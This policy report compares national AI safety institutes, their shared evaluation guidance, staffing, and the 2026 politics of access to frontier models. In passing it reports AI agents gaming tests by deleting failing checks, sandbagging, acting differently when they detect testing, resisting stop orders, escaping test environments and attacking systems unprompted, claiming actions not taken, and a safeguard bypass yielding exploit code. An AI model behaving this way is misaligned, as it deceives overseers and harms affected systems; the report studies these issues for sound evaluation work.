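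This protection makes the final score less precise. If the model answers half of the 50 final questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 37% to 63%, which may be too wide to show whether the model is better than the last one. The members say that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more.

Several settings can change the result, so the evaluator records them. They include how much randomness the model's answers have, how long it may reason, which company's servers run it, and whether its safeguards are on. The evaluator should also run each question more than once and decide how to combine the attempts. Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 20% of attempts, each independent of the others, and the evaluator allows five:

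- the average success rate is 20%
- the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%
- the chance of succeeding in most of the five is about 6%

All three figures describe the same model. The last one matters most to a company that wants a reliable assistant, while someone worried about an attacker who can keep trying would look at the 67%. The members recommend choosing the measure that fits the purpose, and they suggest worst-case figures as an option for assessing risk.

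When the test is ready, the evaluator starts with small runs to catch errors. The full logs should include the model's inputs and outputs, the automatic judge's grades, and the exact versions of the model and the code. People should then read some of the transcripts, especially failures and odd results. A model can score well by cheating, for instance by looking up answers online or deleting a check that it fails. It may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, and the members warn that its written output may not show this.

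They acknowledge that automation tempts evaluators to measure whatever a machine can grade easily, so people should check a sample of the automated judge's verdicts.

### An American draft with British and Singaporean additions

The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to benchmark tests that the US centre had released for public comment by February 2026. The members adopted its three principles for designing a test: comparability between models, resemblance to real use, and control of costs. They also refer evaluators to the draft for more detail at almost every stage.

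Their own additions are aimed at third-party evaluators. They draw on the British institute's methods, including the three-way split of questions, for elicitation, which NIST calls "performance optimisation". They also take an example from Singapore's guide to testing applications, in which hiring software might be set to avoid missing strong candidates or to screen out weak ones. The US centre has therefore shaped the Network's work more than its absence from the tests of agents would suggest.

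The members' guidance does not cover red teaming, AI agents, tests of expert skill, or "propensity" evaluations of how a model tends to behave. It also leaves out human uplift studies, like the British one on viral recovery. An evaluator who followed the guidance perfectly could therefore measure a model's knowledge of viruses without finding out whether the model would help a novice grow one. Research on loss of control depends heavily on the missing tests of agents and propensities.

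The exclusions also affect the ethics camp, since Singapore used red teaming to look for cultural stereotypes. The members give a practical reason for the exclusions, which is that they expect new evaluators to start with automated tests. The members say they may cover the other methods later.

### Three essays from three institutes

The essays that accompanied the Seoul meeting reveal more about the institutes' differences than the jointly written guidance does.

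The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) is about testing products. The same flaw that leads a general-purpose model to make up a historical fact can lead a customer-service chatbot to make up a refund policy. An agent might pay the wrong refund, or claim to have paid one when it hasn't. The institute therefore recommends that evaluators reproduce the application's real tools, filters and memory, and test it the way its users would encounter it. It also recommends deciding in advance which failures are unacceptable however well the system does overall. Its examples come from hiring, medical records and customer service, though that rule would also suit a test of whether a model helps people make nerve agents. The institute wants tests to build the trust that businesses need to adopt AI.

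The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators publish their methods, uncertainties and any conflicts of interest. For example, if a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, so a score of 87 may not show that another model is better. The paper also recommends that evaluators withhold test questions about CBRN weapons or cyberattacks, and working methods for getting round safeguards, and instead describe how they built and checked the test.

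The Canadian institute also proposes that evaluators securely share methods for getting round safeguards with trusted bodies, such as the Network's members, and suggests that members could keep private test questions. This would give the Network a new role in dealing with catastrophic risk. The essay reflects the interests of both parts of Canada's programme, the academics in results that others can check and the government in security.

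France's institute, which has no staff of its own, wrote about limited resources. According to the summary in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it recommends that evaluators first ask what decision a test will inform, for whom, and which results would change that decision. They can then start with light tests and look deeper only if the results give them a reason to. This suits officials advising on national security, who need an answer they can act on. However, a quick test without careful elicitation may miss rare dangers.

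### A standards club, or safety work under another name?

The Network's shift from safety toward technical standards is smaller than it looks, because its members had never tested jointly for weapons or loss of control under the old name either. Its officials now justify testing as a way to build trust and encourage adoption, and its guidance is for evaluators whose clients may be businesses. The methods most useful for studying weapons and loss of control are out of scope, and the members no longer agree that an evaluation needs an account of possible harm.

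The more hopeful interpretation is that neutral language kept the United States involved and preserved methods needed to test for catastrophic risk. Careful elicitation stops an evaluator from declaring a dangerous model harmless. Checks for cheating and test awareness address problems that the safety camp has studied for years. The guidance refers evaluators of agents to a protocol by METR, the nonprofit whose methods the British institute uses. It also cites a paper on reading logs, written jointly by the British and American centres. Other citations are to researchers known for work on algorithmic bias, such as Deborah Raji and Solon Barocas, so the Network has also drawn on the ethics camp's ideas about measurement.

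The methods do carry over to dangerous subjects, but that doesn't show that anyone chose the new name to protect those methods. How much they help with catastrophic risk also depends on whether members apply them to it. The British institute does, but an institute that tests only chatbots for banks would just get better at testing those chatbots.

The next guidance should help show which of these interpretations is right. UK AISI wrote in July that members would give particular attention to "agentic capabilities". A standards club would probably focus on whether agents finish their tasks, use tools correctly, stay within their permissions and report accurately what they did. Singapore's essay already covers most of these questions, and companies need the answers before they let an agent handle refunds.

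If the Network is preserving the camp's methods, the guidance should also explain how to find the most an agent can do given plenty of time and computing power, and how to tell whether it is deliberately underperforming. It should also cover propensity, or what an agent tends to do, including how to test whether an agent still obeys an order to stop when it believes nobody is watching. The phrase "agentic capabilities" leaves it unclear whether the guidance covers propensity, because an agent may be able to resist an order without tending to do so.

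Advice on containing agents during a test would be weaker evidence, because after agents escaped from tests in the summer of 2026, even a body interested only in commercial reliability would want secure test environments. If the members don't cover agents that act against instructions, American objections would be a poor explanation for the omission, since the US centre published its own guidance on such incidents in October.

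## What explains the differences: beliefs, resources or access to models?

The Network's members now share a guide to testing methods, but they still look for different harms. This may be because they hold different beliefs about AI, have different amounts of staff and money, or have access to different models. Beliefs best explain which harms an institute chooses, provided these include what its host ministry cared about before taking up AI. Resources and access better explain how well the institute can test for those harms.

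### Ideas that travel with people

In a 1992 article, *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, the political scientist Peter Haas gave the standard account of how experts shape policy across borders. He defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject that matters to policy. Its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal.

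Haas describes a process that begins when officials face a problem they don't understand and ask experts to interpret it. The experts' answers shape what the officials think their country's interests are. If the experts then take government posts, their ideas become part of the government's routine. In an earlier study of pollution in the Mediterranean, Haas found that support for controls was strongest in countries where marine scientists and ecologists had gained influence inside the administration.

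Ahmed and colleagues called the AI safety camp an "epistemic community", but the camp only partly meets Haas's definition. Its members share a goal and rank dangers the same way, though in McLean's interviews they disagreed about how a catastrophe would happen.

If Haas is right, we would expect institutes to prioritise catastrophic risks where people from the camp hold posts or write the rules. Britain fits this well, because its taskforce shifted its focus towards safety once Ian Hogarth and researchers from the camp arrived. The EU fits too, since at least five of the nine experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter came from the camp or the British institute. The institutes of Japan, Korea and Singapore have no comparable staff, and their published work is mostly about other harms.

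The British case is less clear, though. Hogarth had warned publicly about AI before Rishi Sunak appointed him, so Sunak may have hired people who shared a worry he already had. France and Korea are harder to explain with Haas's argument, because both took up some of the camp's priorities without its people. Korea's institute took its wording on weapons and loss of control from a statement by ministers, and France's institute tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards under the guidance of a defence office.

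### Ideas that change on arrival

In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), the international relations scholar Amitav Acharya asked why Southeast Asian governments accepted some foreign norms and rejected others. He used the term "localization" for how local actors adapt a foreign idea to their own beliefs and practices, by attaching it to something they already do and dropping the parts that clash.

Acharya argues that countries are more likely to adapt a foreign idea to local norms when those norms are already strong, respected insiders promote the idea, and it strengthens existing institutions without threatening their identity. In the 1990s, for example, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) accepted regional security talks, which resembled its own habit of informal consultation, but resisted proposals to give it a say in members' domestic affairs, which clashed with its rule of non-interference.

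Applied to AI, Acharya's account implies that a government will address the dangers an existing agency already handles and neglect the rest. Defence and police agencies have long dealt with weapons and hacking, but before 2023 hardly any official was responsible for the risk of AI escaping human control. France's institute fits this pattern closely. It works on hacking, CBRN hazards and propaganda but has no explicit line of work on loss of control. In Singapore, the agency for the digital economy came to treat safety as a quality of products.

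In its April 2026 plan, Japan's Cabinet Office openly proposed combining the best parts of three foreign approaches. It described Britain and the United States as building their own ability to evaluate AI, the EU and France as setting rules for a market, and Singapore, Canada and Korea as relying on open-source tools and research communities.

The EU's Code of Practice is the clearest case against Acharya's account. Discrimination is a long-standing European concern with its own laws and agencies, yet the drafters moved it to the optional list and made loss of control compulsory. Haas's account explains that result better, because members of the camp drafted the Code.

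Local adaptation can also explain too much, because almost any difference between two institutes can be attributed to it afterwards. A fair test would require stating in advance what a particular host will keep and what it will drop.

### Why the headcounts are hard to compare

In September 2026 the office of Lee Jeong-heon, a Korean lawmaker, compared the resources of four institutes. *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026) reports the figures in detail. The Cabinet Office had made a similar comparison in April.

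| Institute | Staff, Japanese paper of April 2026 | Staff, Korean comparison of September 2026 | Planned staff | Budget in the Korean comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Over 200, including 90 specialists (2025 figure) | About 200, including over 100 technical staff | 300 | ₩121.6 billion |
| US | About 30 (2024 figure) | 34 | 80 | ₩23.2 billion |
| Japan | 31, including shared posts | 31 | 60 in 2026, later 200 | Over ₩80 billion, after a supplementary budget |
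| Korea | Not included | 6 technical evaluators | None given | ₩8.9 billion |

Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) reports that 200 people evaluate AI safety in Britain, 34 in the United States and "a mere" 6 in Korea. The British figure covers the whole institute, including managers and policy staff, while the Korean figure covers one office of seven people, minus the one who works on law. Comparing only technical staff reduces Britain's lead over Korea from about 33 to 1 to about 17 to 1, which is still very large.

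The budgets confirm that the headcounts measure different things. Budget per staff member is about ₩0.6 billion in Britain, ₩0.7 billion in the United States and ₩1.5 billion in Korea. Korea's institute is unlikely to spend twice as much per person as the other two. Its figure is so high because the budget covers the whole institute, while the headcount leaves out most of its staff.

Japan's count of 31 staff includes people who also work for other public bodies, so it overstates how much staff time the institute gets. Korea's count is the same in April and September, which could mean that hiring had barely begun or that the Korean office reused an old figure. In May 2026, the New York Times put the British institute's staff at roughly 100, probably counting only technical employees.

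France's institute employs nobody directly, and Canada and Singapore divide the work between officials and researchers elsewhere, so none of the three has an obvious staff count to put in the table. The EU's count could be either the 40 or so people in the AI Office's safety unit or all 140 in the Office.

Both comparisons also come from people who were arguing for expansion. Lee wanted the Korean institute to have its own budget and the power to hire, and the Cabinet Office was justifying a larger Japanese one. Both had a reason to choose comparisons that made their own country's institute look small, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong.

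### What more money buys

A shortage of staff and equipment limits what an institute can test. According to 김, Korea's institute has five servers for running AI models and rents two of them from a private cloud company. Lee's office said this was not enough to examine the largest models properly. The British institute has priority access to £1.5 billion of national computing resources. In realistic hacking tests, a model has to work for a long time and repeat each attempt, so an institute with few resources may have to use short puzzles instead.

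Resources do less to explain which harms an institute looks for. According to 김, Korea's six evaluators test whether models help with hacking, give out dangerous biological information or let users get round their safeguards. Japan's institute, with about as many people in total as the American centre, mainly wrote guides for companies. The Cabinet Office blamed this on a lack of staff and money. Its figures give that explanation some support, showing ¥380 million for Japan in a 2024 supplementary budget and about ¥1.5 billion for the US centre that year.

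The 2025 supplementary budget was a better test, because it raised the Japanese sum to ¥8.8 billion, 23 times as much. The Cabinet Office planned to spend it on four things:

- ways to evaluate AI, mainly by checking the safety of answers in Japanese, for companies to use
- safety guidelines and checking tools for AI agents
- research, guidelines and possible international standards for robots that work beside people
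- a study of how to evaluate frontier models, agents and robots before release, including preparations for a test facility

The first three extend what the institute already did, while the fourth could bring it closer to the British institute. So extra money widened Japan's agenda without replacing it. None of Canada's research grants pays for tests of whether AI helps people make weapons, which likewise shows that money alone doesn't produce tests for catastrophic risks.

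### The summer when access became political

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Mayer Brown.

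Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same. It suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in.

Users in allied countries lost access without warning, as the University of Surrey noted in a press release. The people shut out included cyber defenders working for America's international partners, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The US government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic then promised chosen US government partners earlier access to its most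 capable models, as well as staff and computing power to help test them. It made no such promise to other governments in that announcement.

The effects reached Britain on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. According to Financial Times reporting relayed in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time the institute had missed a major model before launch. In April it had tested an early version of Mythos, which became the first model to complete its simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Anthropic gave no public reason for the change. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company had limited the model to US organisations and said it was working with the US government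 to widen access. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra, which was released the same week as Mythos 5.1.

By 25 September the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. It wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason, "because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts this as Anthropic's second refusal within a month to submit a model.

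The administration had reversed its request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute would keep its early access. Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models* adds that the institute had also received Gemini 4 Argon, which Google was then withholding from the public over safety concerns.

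Even the best-connected institute outside the United States therefore depends on American companies and the White House. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, called any British strategy that relied on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious". The University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other rather than rely on commercial contracts. Wählisch warns that an institute may also soften its criticism of a developer for fear of losing access to the next model.

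### Why lack of access leads to testing applications

An institute's access determines what it can learn from a test.

| What the institute can use | What it can learn | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model, with the developer's help | What the model can do with safeguards reduced, and whether the safeguards hold, while the developer can still change them | Problems that take longer to find than the developer allows |
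| A released model, used like any customer | What answers the public gets | Abilities hidden by safeguards |
| A model that anyone can download | Almost any ability, including with safeguards removed | The abilities of stronger closed models |
| A company's finished application | Leaks, errors and weak filters in real use | What the same model would do elsewhere |

An institute that tested Fable 5 as an ordinary customer would learn little about the hacking abilities that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5. When Fable 5's filters block a request about hacking, the service passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so many of the answers the institute got about hacking would come from the older model.

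Institutes can get access to applications much more easily than to frontier models. A bank or public agency that is about to adopt a chatbot has its own reason to invite testers, controls the system, and can fix the problems they find. Developers of frontier models have less need for a foreign institute's evaluation. The head of Korea's institute said in 김's November interview that companies don't ask it to evaluate their models just because it wants to, and that Korea would need diplomacy and legal changes to get access. Meanwhile, the institute has tested Korean models and helped organisations check AI they were about to adopt.

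Lack of access makes this choice sensible but not necessary, because some strong models are open to anyone. In July, the US centre tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, for its ability to help with cyberattacks, its biological risks and weaknesses in its safeguards. France's institute tests models for sensitive biological and chemical knowledge, though no developer is known to give it regular early access.

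Access also depends partly on beliefs and resources. Developers had more reason to trust British testers, some of whom were their former colleagues, and Britain could pay for enough testers to return useful results before a launch. An institute that never sought to study catastrophic risk would have had less reason to ask for unreleased models.

### Germany has yet to choose

Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an AI Security Institute (DE-AISI), but most of the choices that will shape it are still open. Wählisch writes that the subject gained wider attention during a public debate about whether criminals could use Mythos against the country's financial system. The institute will analyse the abilities and risks of advanced models and work with other countries on common standards. Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken are competing to host it.

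Bitkom, the digital industry's association, wants an institute that only does research and studies the threats frontier models pose to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) want it to also cover privacy, ethics, human oversight, and AI in hiring, healthcare, public services and policing.

Bitkom's proposal is closer to the camp's priorities, but industry doesn't necessarily share the camp's fears. A narrow remit would also keep the institute away from the everyday products that many German companies sell or use, and Bitkom explicitly wants it to have no regulatory role. DFKI's researchers have their own interest in a wide remit, since it would include more of the subjects academics already study.

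Acharya's theory needs a fair test, and Germany's institute, DE-AISI, offers one. If security officials run the institute, his theory would predict work on hacking and weapons, with little on discrimination or on models that misbehave without an attacker. If a research or digital ministry runs it, privacy and trustworthy products should get more attention. Haas would look instead at the first 20 or so hires. If several come from the British institute or the camp's research groups, loss of control should appear on the agenda whichever ministry is in charge. Resources and access to models would mainly determine whether DE-AISI can do the work it chooses.

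Wählisch is more concerned about what happens after a test. He asks which authority could demand that a company fix a serious danger, and when the federal cybersecurity office, the network regulator or the European AI Office should step in. An institute would need an answer whether it was defence-minded or socially minded, because it could not make a developer change anything by publishing a report.

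### A shared alarm and different responses

Mythos worried people far outside the camp. Jones reports that an earlier version prompted crisis meetings of finance ministers and central bankers, and that Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, thought it deserved every finance minister's attention. The same alarm prompted Germany's debate, the revision of Japan's national AI plan and Singapore's search for early access to models. On cyberattacks, governments' priorities have therefore moved closer to each other and to one of the camp's own priorities.

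Their responses to the alarm differed much more. In Washington, officials tried to secure American systems before letting allies see new models. In Seoul, according to Nam (2026) in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, the presidential AI adviser Ha Jung-woo warned that export controls could return at any time and concluded that Korea must be able to build its own frontier models. Many people in the AI safety camp would see another government racing to build such models as part of the problem.

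Japan mainly wanted help with defence. In early November its government planned to ask American AI companies for early information about software vulnerabilities (iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*). Days later it announced emergency measures that included AI and cyber rescue teams (ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks*, 2026). Google offered Japanese agencies, financial institutions and operators of critical infrastructure early use of Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber, a model for finding and repairing flaws (Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools*).

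The access Japan asked for differs from what the British institute wants. A hospital needs to know which flaw to repair before an attacker finds it, and can use a defensive tool without learning how the model would behave under other instructions. An evaluator needs freedom to provoke the model and report what it does. A government could get everything Japan asked for without its institute ever having tested a frontier model before release.

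Fear of cyberattacks can even make institutes less willing to cooperate. A model that finds flaws in any country's software is valuable to whoever has it first, which gives governments a reason to withhold it from allies. Institutes can more easily discuss a model's tendency to deceive its testers, because no country gains much by keeping that finding secret.

Alarm about hacking could still lead more officials to the camp's central concern. In the summer of 2026 AI agents attacked real systems without instructions, so cybersecurity staff had to consider attacks that no person had ordered. American security agencies have since written guidance on such incidents. Officials can address them without joining the camp or accepting its views about superintelligence.

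A common identity would need more contact between people. Haas says an epistemic community depends on shared values and standards of evidence as well as a common subject. Professionals usually acquire those values and standards by training and working together. Canada and Britain have agreed to explore staff exchanges, but most of the agreements that followed the Mythos alarm are about models, test methods and software flaws.
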